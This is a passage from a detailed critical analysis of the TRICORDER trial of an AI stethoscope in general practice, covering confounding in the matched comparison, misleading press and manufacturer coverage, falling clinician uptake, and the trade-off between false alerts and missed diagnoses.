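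An effect like this could be large enough to produce the published ratio. Suppose the AI stethoscope has no effect on diagnosis, and that each year 20 in every 1,000 people with suggestive symptoms and 2 in every 1,000 people without them are diagnosed with heart failure. If 60% of the examined patients and 20% of the controls have such symptoms, there will be 12.8 diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients and 5.6 per 1,000 controls, a ratio of 2.3.

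A hidden factor could explain the whole ratio of 2.33 for heart failure if it were about 4.1 times as common among examined patients as among controls and also made a diagnosis about 4.1 times as likely. This figure comes from a standard formula, the ratio plus the square root of (the ratio × (the ratio − 1)). A factor with a strength of only 1.9 on both counts could bring the lower end of the interval down to 1. Breathlessness, swollen ankles or a GP's general unease about a patient could plausibly be that strong.

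The figure for atrial fibrillation is 6.4, which seems more demanding. But a GP can often feel atrial fibrillation as an irregular pulse, which is an obvious reason to use a stethoscope that also records an ECG. At a control practice, the same patient would probably have an ordinary ECG and get the same diagnosis, but the matched control may be someone whose pulse was regular. This could help explain why atrial fibrillation has the highest of the three ratios, although it is also the condition that the algorithms detect most accurately.

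The local guideline makes the distortion worse for heart failure because it calls for an NT-proBNP blood test whenever a GP already suspects the condition. A patient who was examined with the device, had the blood test anyway and turned out to have heart failure counts towards the higher rate, even though the AI did not affect the diagnosis.

### The investigators' case and Lumley's criticism

In their abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues conclude that use of the stethoscope was "independently associated" with higher detection of all three conditions, meaning that the association remained after adjustment for the other factors in the model. This does not show that the stethoscope caused the extra diagnoses, and the investigators do not say in that sentence that it did. Kelshiker went further when explaining the main result, telling Medcalf that practical barriers had limited the technology's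 overall impact, which implies that it would have found more disease if clinicians had used it more.

The device may have helped GPs detect heart disease when they used it. In earlier accuracy studies, the algorithms picked up real information about the heart, so GPs who acted on the results would be expected to diagnose more of the patients they examined with it. Diagnosis rates among these patients were higher for all three conditions. Low use of the device could also have hidden a modest benefit in the trial's overall results.

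The agreement among the three conditions is weaker evidence than it looks. A GP who is worried about a patient's heart will often look for several problems at once, and the three diseases tend to occur in the same people, so confounding by indication would also raise all three ratios.

Pillay treats the matched comparison as showing cause and effect. Under the heading "The Per-Protocol Signal Is the Real Story", he argues that when clinicians used the device, it detected significantly more disease and detected it earlier. Dougherty was more careful, telling Hinze that the AI "can support diagnosis in everyday general practice" if it is easy to use and clinicians use it consistently.

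Lumley accepts on StatsChat that the difference "could be a real benefit of the new device". But he objects that "we no longer really have randomised evidence on that question", so the answer depends on how similar the researchers managed to make the two groups. He also notes that the device has to do better than an ordinary stethoscope and a doctor's judgement. Controls who had merely attended a consultation do not provide that comparison.

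A better control group would have been patients whose GP had listened to their heart with an ordinary stethoscope. In both groups, the GP would then at least have decided that the heart was worth checking. Such patients may be hard to find in a database, because GPs don't always code a routine examination.

The investigators could also check for confounding by comparing diagnosis rates for a condition that the stethoscope is not designed to detect. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) would be a good choice because it causes similar breathlessness. If examined patients also received many more new COPD diagnoses than their matched controls, the likely reason would be that clinicians had examined people who were already unwell. Similar rates in the two groups would make the ratios for heart disease much more convincing. This check would work best for diagnoses made soon after the examination,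 since a doctor who has ruled out heart failure may go on to test the lungs.

### Checking the ratio against the randomised result

If the stethoscope caused all of the 2.33 ratio, the practices that had it should also have made more diagnoses in total. The upper end of the randomised result corresponds to about 26 extra heart failure diagnoses. The table compares this with the number that 12,725 examinations would have added in that case. This is a rough calculation from the published figures, not a result from the trial's investigators.

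| Yearly heart failure diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients, without the device | Diagnoses expected anyway | Extra diagnoses if the device caused the whole 2.33 ratio | Largest ratio that fits 26 extra diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 34 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 64 | 85 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 127 | 169 | 1.2 |

At a rate of 5 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, for example, 12,725 patients would have about 64 diagnoses in a year without the device. A rate 2.33 times as high would add about 85, which is more than three times the largest increase consistent with the randomised result.

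The underlying rate is probably higher than the 2 per 1,000 in the top row. Control practices exceeded that rate across all their patients, and the examined patients were older and had more of the illnesses that lead to heart failure. The middle row matches the European rate in the protocol. The practices found heart failure at several times the rate that Kelshiker and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. That much lower rate would give only about 10 extra diagnoses and remove the conflict.

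The calculation assumes that each examination was of a different patient and that every patient was followed for a full year. It also assumes that the device helped the unlinked half of the patients as much as the linked half, and that it made no difference to anyone else. Some of these assumptions make the estimates too high. If the 12,725 examinations covered 10,000 people, and the trial followed them for an average of six months afterwards, the extra diagnoses would fall to 13, 33 and 67. The top row would then fit easily, but the middle row would still be slightly too high.

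Other choices favour the device. The figure of 26 comes from the most favourable end of the interval, whereas the trial's central estimate was that the stethoscope group had fewer diagnoses. If the training also made GPs more alert to heart failure in people they did not examine with the device, those diagnoses would account for some of the 26.

The estimated counts in the first table suggest that the linked patients had about 20 more heart failure diagnoses than their controls. If the unlinked patients benefited equally, the device would have added about 40. This estimate does not depend on the underlying rate or the length of follow-up. It is above 26, but the counts are so small that the true number could easily be anywhere from about 12 to 68. The two results can therefore both be correct, though they are most consistent if the stethoscope's real effect was smaller than 2.33.

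If the device raised only diagnoses of heart failure with a low ejection fraction, which make up about half of the total, those diagnoses would have to reach 3.7 times their usual rate for the overall ratio to be 2.33. Chance findings of other types of heart failure would lower this figure somewhat, but the increase would still be a lot to expect from a test that misses about one in five people with a low ejection fraction.

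The sensitivity of 20% to 40% that Klinglmueller took from the Lancet paper gives another reason for doubt. If this range applies to new diagnoses of heart failure, the AI had flagged at most 40% of the examined patients who were later diagnosed, and the rest were diagnosed despite a negative result. Even if doctors would have missed every flagged patient without the device, diagnoses after a negative result would still be 1.4 to 1.9 times as frequent among the examined patients as all diagnoses were in the control group.

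The AI did not prompt those diagnoses. The most likely explanation is that clinicians used the device on patients who were already more likely to have heart failure, though training may also have made them more thorough. This argument depends on a second-hand figure, which may refer to another disease or include illnesses that doctors had diagnosed before the trial.

All these results are consistent with the device slightly increasing diagnosis rates among examined patients. They are harder to reconcile with a doubling of those rates, unless the patients were at little more than average risk. A similar calculation for atrial fibrillation or valve disease would require the confidence intervals from the randomised comparison.

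### From the congress talk to the wire stories

The public heard about the matched comparison five months before the randomised result. Bächtiger presented TRICORDER on Saturday 30 August 2025 at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Madrid. Radcliffe Cardiology's *ESC Congress 2025 Releases its Late-Breaking Scientific Programme* lists the session, which was for new trials of AI. The analysis changed between the talk and the paper. Lumley writes on StatsChat that the presentation used the per-protocol analysis, and stresses that the trial had already finished by then.

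Lumley quotes the Guardian's report that people examined with the tool were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as "similar patients who were not examined using the technology". This fairly describes the matched comparison, as long as readers know that "similar" means the patients had similar records.

The BBC's *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds* interpreted the ratio differently, reporting that people who had heart failure were 2.33 times more likely to have it detected if they were examined with the device. To know that, the researchers would have needed to find out how many people in each group had heart failure, including undiagnosed cases, but they knew only how many were diagnosed. If the examined group had 2.33 times as much heart failure to begin with, its diagnosis rate would be 2.33 times as high even if doctors found the same share of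 cases in both groups. The BBC also described the comparison as covering all of the more than 12,000 examined patients, when it covered only the half whom the investigators could link to records.

Galvin (2025) was more cautious. *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, published by Euronews on 1 September, covered false alerts and falling use, but wrongly stated that all 1.5 million patients in the study had symptoms of heart failure. The 1.5 million were all the patients registered with the 205 practices, and most were healthy. Neither Galvin nor the BBC mentioned that practices with the stethoscope had found no more heart failure than those without it.

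In its announcement on 9 September, the manufacturer, Eko Health (2025), called the trial a "historic leap" and "one of the largest randomized evaluations of AI ever conducted in routine care". It listed the three ratios from the matched comparison as the results and left out the result of the randomised comparison. A reader would naturally assume that the ratios came from comparing randomised groups. The release also credits Peters with a remark about upgrading "the humble stethoscope" for the 21st century, but the BBC and Galvin both attribute the same sentence to Sonya Babu-Narayan, clinical director of the British Heart Foundation.

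A week later, the trade publication Diagnostics World News (2025) made the mistake even easier. It said the study had looked for differences in the detection of heart failure and in the share of diagnoses made through hospital, the trial's two main endpoints. It then listed "impressive" findings, starting with the 2.3-fold ratio, which was not a result for either endpoint.

The Lancet published the full paper online on 28 January 2026. In the abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues give the randomised result first and state in their interpretation that the stethoscope did not significantly increase detection. Lumley credits the researchers and the journal for this order, but gives The Lancet less credit for announcing in its publicity that the devices "show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions".

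Medcalf used almost the same headline for Imperial College London's notice, which was based on The Lancet's press materials. The notice does report the lack of an overall increase in its third paragraph. It also calls the matched comparison a subgroup analysis, a term that normally means comparing the randomised groups within one kind of patient, such as women or people over 70. Its figure of "nearly twice as many new heart failure cases" fits the published ratio for valve disease, 1.92, but not the one for heart failure, 2.33.

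*AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, published by Imperial BRC, the research centre that supported the trial, repeated this figure. It opened by saying that the stethoscope spots serious heart conditions "faster and more frequently in primary care", and gave the main result two paragraphs later. Digital Health likewise opened its February report with the claim that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure.

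Eko Health again gave only the ratios for examined patients in *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), released on 29 January, although the randomised result was public by then. In the release, Peters says the results confirm that clinicians can safely use AI in routine care "to improve population-level outcomes", but the trial's main endpoint, which was a population-level outcome, did not improve.

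Some of the wire coverage reversed the main finding. According to Medcalf, introducing the technology "didn't significantly increase the overall number of heart failure diagnoses", although detection was higher when doctors used it. *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases*, a syndicated story published by NDTV, merges these two statements into the claim that introducing the technology to doctors "led to a substantially faster and more frequent ...". The story later reports that overall detection rates were similar in the two groups.

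NDTV also attributed the work to "a team of Spanish researchers" and quoted Sergio Cinza-Sanjurjo, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, as the corresponding author. Gulf News' *AI stethoscope shows promise in detecting heart disease earlier* called him the lead author. The trial was led from Imperial College London, and Cinza-Sanjurjo is not an author of its protocol. His quoted remarks are about the promise of AI in primary care generally, so he may well have written a commentary on the trial that someone mistook for the paper.

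In July 2026, some coverage still gave the matched ratios without the main result. *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection* (Hodson, 2026) cited TRICORDER as an example of the "larger, randomized studies" behind Eko's algorithms. It gave the number of practices as 206 and reported that detection had increased 1.9 times for valve disease, 2.3 times for heart failure and 3.5 times for atrial fibrillation.

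## How much clinicians used the device and why use fell

Clinicians made 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, according to the trial's abstract by Kelshiker and colleagues. That is about 133 for each of the 96 practices that had the device, and is equal to about 1.8% of the number of patients registered there. The abstract reports 972 clinical users, about ten per practice, so the average user made 13 examinations, or roughly one every four weeks over a year. Pillay, who summarised the full Lancet paper, describes the 972 as staff trained to use the device, so some may never have used it on a patient.

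### Planned and actual use

Practices averaged 11 examinations a month, so use was not low by the trial's own standard. Kelshiker and colleagues had planned for five a month, or 60 a year, and had set that rate as the steering committee's alarm level for low use.

The standard was low, though, since 60 examinations a year is little more than one a week for a practice with 8,500 patients. At that rate, a practice would have needed one examination in 12 to reveal an otherwise missed case to reach the target of about five extra heart failure diagnoses. With 133 examinations, it would have needed one in 27, which is still a high proportion when clinicians choose whom to examine and already suspect some of the cases.

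If the stethoscope added 5 diagnoses per 1,000 examinations, more than twice the rate at the favourable end of the randomised result, a practice would need about 19 examinations a week to find five more cases in a year. Use fell far short of that, which supports the investigators' view that low use limited the trial's effect. But they had planned for even less use. If every practice had made 60 examinations, the trial would have had fewer than half as many examinations as it did, and a smaller chance of showing any benefit.

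### A few practices made a third of the recordings

Use also varied widely between practices. According to Pillay, five practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth of the total. The table applies these shares to the 12,725 examinations, taking "nearly a fifth" as 19%.

| Practices | Examinations per practice | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol's planning figure | 60 | 5 |
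| All 96 | 133 | 11 |
| The busiest | about 2,400 | about 200 |
| The next four | about 480 | about 40 |
| The other 91 | about 92 | about 8 |

Even the average for the other 91 practices may be well above what a typical practice did. If 20 of them made 250 examinations each, the remaining 71 would have made about 48 each, below the planning figure. The published averages therefore can't show whether most practices reached that figure.

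The busiest practice made about ten examinations every working day. Its total equalled a third of the average patient list in the stethoscope group, so the practice probably examined many people with no sign of heart disease, unless it was unusually large or examined the same patients repeatedly. The research team had encouraged wide use. During the rollout, Kelshiker asked staff at one London practice to use the stethoscope on "every and any adult that comes into the practice", according to a newspaper report republished by Today in the Markets. That was far more than the one or two patients a week in the protocol.

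This uneven use makes both of the trial's comparisons harder to interpret. Nearly one in five of the examined patients in the matched comparison came from the busiest practice, if the investigators could link its patients to their records as often as everyone else's. The way its clinicians chose patients and coded diagnoses would then have strongly influenced the ratios. In the randomised comparison, the planned model limits the influence of any one unusual practice, so extra cases found at one or two practices that used the device heavily would have raised the estimated effect less than the same number spread across all 96.

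### How far use fell

Digital Health reported that 70% of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it, or used it infrequently, after 12 months. Pillay writes that nearly 40% were no longer using it by month 12. The figures are consistent if the 40% are part of the 70%. In that case, about 38 of the 96 practices would have stopped using it, another 29 or so would have used it infrequently, and about 29 would still have used it regularly. Neither source defines infrequent use, so the boundary between infrequent and regular use is uncertain.

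Euronews (2025) wrote that 70% of practices had stopped using the stethoscopes "regularly", but National Health Executive, a trade magazine, left out "regularly" and wrote that 70% had stopped using the device, which is almost twice Pillay's figure. Kelshiker understated the decline when he told Medcalf that use had declined "in some practices". Use fell in most practices, unless many had hardly used the stethoscope to begin with.

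Early enthusiasm for the stethoscope was a poor guide to later use. Yasmin Razak, the senior GP at the practice in the newspaper report, had used it for a few weeks and had taken it on a home visit. She said uptake across practices "speaks for itself". But those practices had agreed to take the device, and few of them can have had it for long.

Use of other digital tools has fallen in a similar way. *Implementation and Evaluation of the Stroke Triage App Among Paramedics* reports that use of an app for assessing possible strokes peaked early and then fell, which it calls "novelty fade". Experienced paramedics saw the app as an extra step, and they met few patients who needed it because fewer than 5% of ambulance journeys involve a suspected stroke.

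Low use is also common in general practice. The review *Asthma clinical decision support systems in primary care* found three small trials that measured how often clinicians used software offering advice on asthma. Clinicians used it for 8% of eligible patients in one trial and at 20% and 34% of opportunities in the other two. Use declined rapidly in the trial with the 34% figure. TRICORDER's 1.8% is not comparable with these figures because it is a share of all registered patients, most of whom didn't need a heart examination. A fair comparison would require knowing how often clinicians listened to a heart with any stethoscope, which GPs don't always record.

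Clinicians do keep using some AI tools. At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, more than 4,800 clinicians have used an AI scribe, software that drafts the notes of a consultation. According to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, established users still used it in 70% of eligible appointments after a year. That figure makes use look higher than it was overall, because it includes only clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times, far more than the average TRICORDER user used the stethoscope. Still, the scribe had an advantage over the stethoscope because it reduced doctors' typing instead of adding to it.

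### The steps in a ten-minute appointment

A recording takes 15 seconds, but a GP has to do several other things to use the result, and an appointment usually lasts only ten minutes. Pillay suggests, as an illustration, that a recording might add "two minutes of friction", or a fifth of the appointment. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the added time.

Clinicians had to charge the AI stethoscope and connect it to their own phones before they could use it. Fetching one should have been easy, because the research team put them in the consulting rooms. Razak named pairing and regular charging as extra steps that she and others would have to get used to, and she thought the unfamiliar design might put off older doctors. A GP who found the device flat or disconnected could use an ordinary stethoscope, which needs no battery. Staff turnover would have made these problems worse, because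 newcomers missed the research team's only scheduled training visit.

Next, the clinician needs a clean signal, which Pillay writes was sometimes frustrating to get. Research teams working under easier conditions had already lost 7% to 9% of recordings to poor ECGs. A GP who gets no result has to move the device and try again. The electrodes also need bare skin, whereas a doctor in a hurry can listen through a thin shirt with an ordinary stethoscope.

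Reading the result is probably the quickest step, since the app gives a yes or a no for each condition, but the answer is rarely interesting. If specificity was above 90%, as Klinglmueller reported on StatsChat, someone who made 13 examinations would have seen about one positive result for low ejection fraction. Follow-up tests did not confirm heart failure in two thirds of the people flagged for it, so an average user might have found one real case every two or three years. This rough estimate, based on second-hand figures, suggests why a clinician might lose interest even if the device worked as intended. The paramedics with the stroke app also rarely got an interesting answer.

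The stethoscope's software was not connected to the electronic health record, and Pillay writes that clinicians had to enter results in patients' notes by hand. He reports that the barrier they cited most often was poor fit with the way they already worked. Kelshiker also told Medcalf that the device "added extra steps to routine care" and was not well integrated with record systems.

The lack of a connection between the app and patient records may also have limited the research, since the investigators could not link about half of the people examined to their records. If the app had taken the patient's identity directly from the record, clinicians would not have had to supply it separately, and the matched comparison could have included many more patients.

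Finally, a positive result gives the GP more to do. If the patient came about a sore knee, the GP has to explain an unexpected heart problem, arrange an NT-proBNP test and check the result later. The newspaper report says the blood test usually took a couple of weeks locally. A busy GP can avoid this work by not making the recording.

The local guideline also gave GPs little reason to use the device on the patients they were most worried about, because those patients needed the blood test whatever the stethoscope showed. The stethoscope's result made the most difference in patients whom the GP did not suspect of having heart failure, but GPs are least likely to think of using a heart test on those patients.

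Clinicians have also tended to use other AI tools to confirm what they already thought. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes the SupportPrim trial, in which clinicians used the tool mainly to reinforce their existing practice. According to the same review, few studies measured use properly, so TRICORDER's investigators did better than most by making use a trial outcome.

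### What clinicians wanted changed

Clinicians asked by the investigators what would most improve uptake ranked integration with the electronic health record above financial incentives, according to Pillay. He concludes that they "didn't want to be paid more to use it". The ranking doesn't show this, because clinicians may have wanted both, and people asked about their motives may be reluctant to put money first. Those who had given up on the stethoscope may also have been less likely to answer. The European Society of Cardiology's *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care* (2025) lists a congress presentation on use and incentives in TRICORDER, so the team did look at payment separately.

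Integration with the record system would remove the typing and perhaps the need to identify the patient twice, but the stethoscope would still need charging, some signals would still be poor, and the wait for a blood test would be just as long. Pillay's main evidence for integration is EAGLE, an American trial in which the record system alerted clinicians to an AI result. But EAGLE's algorithm read ECGs that patients were having anyway, so nobody had to make an extra recording. Comparing EAGLE with TRICORDER therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the record system.

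Alerts inside the patient record can fail too. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that AI prediction and decision-support tools that had neutral or mixed results often interrupted clinicians with an alert that required a response. In one of these trials, the AI found many more possible missing diagnoses than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve. Connecting the stethoscope to the record would save work if it filed results automatically, but might not if it added another pop-up.

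Others have proposed different remedies. Imperial BRC emphasises frequent use and proper training. Dougherty, of the National Heart Foundation of Australia, told Hinze that the device should be part of the record system and that clinicians should target higher-risk patients. Targeting would give each clinician more true positives for the same effort, which might help keep them interested. It would also mean giving up the idea of examining every adult, so clinicians would lose the chance to find disease in people nobody considers at risk.

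### What the team could change during the trial

The investigators had foreseen that clinicians might lose interest. After its six-month review, the steering committee could order changes such as repeat training or a connection with the health record. Clinicians were still asking for that connection when the investigators surveyed them, so the team seems not to have made it during the trial.

Practices also received little feedback on their own use. The six-monthly emails were due to go to one nominated clinician at each practice. They were planned to cover positive results and what clinicians did about them, but not the number of recordings, so a practice where use was falling might have had no reminder of it.

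The review was also scheduled too early. It was due six months after the first practice was randomised, around the end of April 2024, before the last practices had joined. The committee would have seen some practices' enthusiastic first weeks and little of the later decline in use.

The alarm could also fail to detect low use at most practices, because it depended on the average across all of them. The five busiest practices together made about 360 recordings a month, averaged over the year. The alarm level was an average of five recordings a month per practice, or 480 in total across 96 practices. The other 91 practices could therefore have averaged little more than one recording a month each without triggering the alarm.

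## False alerts, missed cases and follow-up tests

About two thirds of the people the AI stethoscope flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it when doctors followed up with a blood test or heart scan. News reports have repeated this figure since the 2025 congress in Madrid, but they don't explain how the investigators calculated it.

### Who was counted

The two-thirds figure for false alerts seems to come from a British Heart Foundation press release, which Fox News quoted. Kelshiker and colleagues leave it out of the trial's abstract. Rai writes in *AI stethoscope trial shows promise for early heart disease detection* that further tests "later cleared" the wrongly flagged patients, and Digital Health also refers to people who had a further test. If the figure covers only people who were tested, it leaves out anyone whose GP saw the alert and did not act on it. GPs were probably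 more likely to test patients who looked ill, so the share of all alerts that were false could be higher than two thirds.

The arithmetic also suggests that the count was selective. If the algorithm performed as it did in the American study by Guo and colleagues, about 12% of the people examined would need to have had a low ejection fraction for a third of its alerts to be right. The share was only 10% even among people attending London clinics for heart scans.

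The second-hand specificity of above 90% raises a similar problem. At exactly 90%, the algorithm would wrongly flag about 640 of the roughly 6,400 patients whom the investigators could link to records. If these false alerts were two thirds of all alerts, the remaining third would be about 320 people with heart failure. But the width of the interval in the matched comparison suggests only about 35 new diagnoses of heart failure among these patients. The two-thirds figure may leave out many flagged people whom nobody tested, or include patients whose heart failure was already known. If neither is true, the specificity must have been far above 90%.

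Two other things could have inflated the count of false alerts. The algorithm looks for a low ejection fraction, but the doctors were checking for heart failure. A patient with an ejection fraction of 38% and no symptoms does not have heart failure, so a correct alert could be counted as false. The blood test can also wrongly clear a patient, because obesity and some heart drugs lower NT-proBNP.

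### Why most alerts are false when few people are ill

The number of false alerts depends on the stethoscope's specificity and on how many of the people examined are healthy, though Galvin attributes the alerts to its "apparent oversensitivity". Guo and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 78.3%. If 20 of 1,000 people have a low ejection fraction, a test with these figures would correctly flag about 16 of them and wrongly flag 21.7% of the other 980, or about 213 people. So 16 of the 229 alerts, or about 7%, would be correct.

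The table gives the same calculation for higher-risk groups. The last column shows how often people with a negative result have a low ejection fraction.

| People with a low ejection fraction, per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of alerts that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 213 | 4 | 7% | 1 in 170 |
| 50 | 39 | 206 | 11 | 16% | 1 in 67 |
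| 100 | 78 | 195 | 22 | 28% | 1 in 32 |
| 300 | 233 | 152 | 67 | 60% | 1 in 9 |

The number of false alerts falls only slowly down the table because most people in every row are healthy. The share of alerts that are correct rises mainly because there are more real cases. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues put the prevalence of all types of heart failure in adults at 2%, so a practice that used the stethoscope on everyone would get results close to those in the top row.

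The stethoscope also gives three results at once, and each can be wrong. In Eko's own tests, specificity was about 94% for atrial fibrillation and 85% for murmurs. If the three algorithms' errors were independent, 38% of people with none of the three conditions would get at least one false alert. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the same people tend to get false alerts from more than one algorithm.

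### From an alert to a scan

A patient who comes in about a sore knee might get a positive result for low ejection fraction. Under the local guideline, the GP would then order an NT-proBNP test, which requires a blood sample, some laboratory work and a couple of weeks of waiting. If the level is below 400, heart failure is unlikely and follow-up usually stops. If each false alert also takes up one extra ten-minute appointment, the 213 false alerts in the first row of the table would use about 35 hours of clinic time. Making all 1,000 recordings would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, the figure Pillay uses as an illustration.

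The blood test stops most false alerts from leading to a scan, but nobody has reported how many still do. If one in five of those 213 people had a level above 400, about 43 would have an unnecessary scan, and most of the 16 people the algorithm flagged correctly would also be scanned. Bachtiger and colleagues describe an NHS-wide shortage of staff who perform these scans, so each unnecessary scan may delay someone else's.

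The blood test is also a weaker check on the algorithm because atrial fibrillation can cause false positives on both. It raises NT-proBNP, and the algorithm's specificity was only 50% in people with permanent atrial fibrillation. Such a patient could easily test positive on both with an ejection fraction above 40%. The guideline would then call for urgent referral and treatment, so some patients could take heart failure drugs for a few weeks before a scan showed that they didn't need them.

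False alerts for the other two conditions lead to different tests. A GP can check for atrial fibrillation with an ordinary ECG, which is quick and cheap. But a normal ECG a week later doesn't prove that the alert was false, because the atrial fibrillation may have stopped by then. The patient may therefore need longer monitoring.

No blood test can filter the alerts for valve disease, so a GP who takes one seriously has to order a scan. In the American comparison with ordinary stethoscopes that Hinze reported, the AI raised about 45 false alerts among the 344 patients without audible valve disease, and the clinicians raised about 15. The AI found six more cases than the clinicians, or one for about every five extra false alerts. The researchers thought the extra false alerts were a risk to balance against earlier detection, and it may well be reasonable to do five more scans to find one more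 case of moderate or severe valve disease.

Eko argues that its technology could reduce unnecessary follow-up. According to Hodson, Eko's newest algorithm can tell structural murmurs from innocent ones when used with a different stethoscope, the CORE 500, and more accurate listening could lead to better referrals. This may be true of the newer product, but in the comparison with clinicians, relying on the AI would have sent more healthy people for scans.

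Scans can also find valve disease that needs no treatment. The European Society of Cardiology says that valve disease can affect more than half of adults over 65. Much of this must be mild, since moderate-to-severe disease is much less common at that age. Someone who learns they have a slightly leaky valve may go through repeat scans and worry without any benefit.

Nobody seems to have measured how much worry the false alerts caused. Someone with a false alert and a raised NT-proBNP could spend a month thinking they might have heart failure, even if the clinic met its two-week target. The trial could not have detected this, because the investigators took their outcomes from health records and had no direct contact with patients. Their planned measure of quality of life was the number of healthy days spent at home, which would usually include days spent waiting anxiously for a scan.

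### False alerts in people with other heart problems

Many false alerts occur in people who have some heart abnormality. Of the 543 false positives in the American study, about 25% had an ejection fraction between 41% and 49%, and 63% had atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block, a pacemaker or a wide QRS complex. Some people will have belonged to both groups, so between 70 and 201 of the 543 had none of these problems.

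Whether such an alert does harm depends on what the patient and the GP already knew. An alert for a breathless woman with an ejection fraction of 45% is wrong by the study's definition, but Bachtiger and colleagues argue that her GP would want to know, because such patients fall within the range of heart failure and need further tests. For a man with a pacemaker, an alert caused by the pacemaker provides no new information and may lead to a blood test and a scan. Guo and colleagues counted past diagnoses as well as current findings, so the 63% includes many people whose doctors already knew about the problem.

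People with a borderline ejection fraction (41–50%) also accounted for only 47 of the 268 false alerts in London, while 215 were in people with an ejection fraction of 50–70%. Bachtiger and colleagues write that false positives "occurred most frequently" in the borderline group. That group did have the highest rate of false positives, but few people were in it.

Both research teams also suggest that a false alert may be an early warning. In the Mayo Clinic's original study, people with an adequate ejection fraction were about four times as likely to develop a low one later if the network had flagged them. But that network read 12-lead hospital ECGs and looked for an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. The higher risk may still be small, and some of the flagged people probably had borderline heart function already. Bachtiger and colleagues planned to follow the people the stethoscope had wrongly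 flagged to see whether they were also at higher risk. Even if they are, someone would still have to show that monitoring them more closely improves their health.

### Missed cases and false reassurance

A false alert leads to extra tests for the patient. A missed case does harm if the GP trusts the negative result and drops a test they would have ordered without it. Otherwise the patient is no worse off, because an ordinary stethoscope would probably have missed a weak heart too.

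Even with a usable recording, the algorithm missed 22.5% of people with a low ejection fraction in the American study. It will also miss most cases of heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. On StatsChat, Klinglmueller gave a sensitivity of 20–40%. If that range applies to heart failure, the device missed at least 60% of cases in the trial.

A negative result is most reassuring in patients who were already unlikely to have a low ejection fraction. In the first row of the table above, a negative result reduces the chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 170. In a group of patients with worrying symptoms, of whom 30% have a low ejection fraction, it reduces the chance to about 11%, still far too high to stop investigating. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, in line with Klinglmueller's account, a negative result in the same group would reduce the chance only to 25%.

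To guard against this, the local guideline calls for a blood test whenever the GP suspects heart failure, whatever the stethoscope's result. But the GP listens to the chest, hears about the patient's breathlessness and sees the app's result within the same few minutes, so a negative one could remove a mild suspicion. The guideline would then no longer require the blood test.

The wording on the screen may make this more likely. In the version that Guo and colleagues tested, a negative result reads "normal ejection fraction detected", even if the true figure is 45%. Even when the message is accurate, the patient may still have heart failure with a normal ejection fraction, and a GP who has forgotten the details of the training may not realise that this is possible.

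A missed case of atrial fibrillation can lead to a stroke that an anticoagulant might have prevented, and a missed case of valve disease can mean that an operation comes too late. The AI detected more audible valve disease than the American clinicians did, so it could reduce missed cases overall, as long as GPs kept using their own judgement after a negative result.

Bachtiger and colleagues suggest that, because scans are expensive and staff are scarce, the high negative predictive value could help clinics decide whom to scan first. Using negative results this way would need more caution. If clinics had gone further and scanned only flagged patients, 352 of the 979 people in their study with a usable recording would have had a scan and 627 would not. Those 627 included 15 with a low ejection fraction, as well as anyone whose scan would have revealed valve disease or another problem. Scanning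 flagged patients first would be safer than scanning only those patients.

### Choosing between the two errors

Raising the algorithm's threshold reduces false alerts but makes the algorithm miss more cases. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 have a low ejection fraction, the lower of the two thresholds tested in London finds 17 of the 20 and wrongly flags 299 people, while the higher one finds 14 and wrongly flags 132. The higher threshold therefore avoids roughly 60 false alerts for each extra case it misses. If 100 of the 1,000 people have a low ejection fraction, it avoids only about 12 per extra missed case.

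Guo and colleagues set their threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This common method implies a judgement about how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alert. When 20 people in 1,000 have the condition, one missed case lowers the sum by as much as 49 false alerts do. When 100 have it, one missed case counts the same as 9 false alerts. The weighting depends only on how common the condition is, not on how bad a missed case or an unnecessary blood test is for a patient. Bachtiger and colleagues suggest that different groups of patients may need different thresholds, which would let doctors decide openly how to weigh missed cases against false alerts.

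### Whom to test

The researchers advise GPs to use the device when a patient's symptoms suggest heart disease, but not for "routine checks in healthy people", in the words of a British Heart Foundation release quoted by Fox News. According to National Health Executive, this is to avoid unnecessary anxiety and testing. The advice has changed since the rollout, when Kelshiker encouraged one practice to use the stethoscope on any adult who came in.

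The calculations above support the advice. There are about 13 false alerts for every correct one in the group where 20 people in 1,000 have a low ejection fraction, compared with between two and three in the group where 100 in 1,000 do. Patients with symptoms also have more to gain from follow-up tests, which may explain their breathlessness even if the cause is not a weak heart.

However, the advice limits what the stethoscope can add, because patients whose GP already suspects heart failure should have the blood test anyway. Nobody would otherwise look for heart disease in healthy-looking patients, but nearly all alerts in this group are false. The device seems most likely to be useful between these extremes, for example in a tired 70-year-old with diabetes whose GP has not thought of heart failure. Dougherty suggested to Hinze that clinicians target higher-risk patients, which would include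 such people whether or not they had typical symptoms.

Guo and colleagues favour wider testing. They estimate that 3–6% of people have a weakened heart without symptoms, and argue that early treatment works. But they write that longer studies are needed to show whether finding these people with the stethoscope improves their health and is worth the cost.

### The unmeasured effect on referrals and scans

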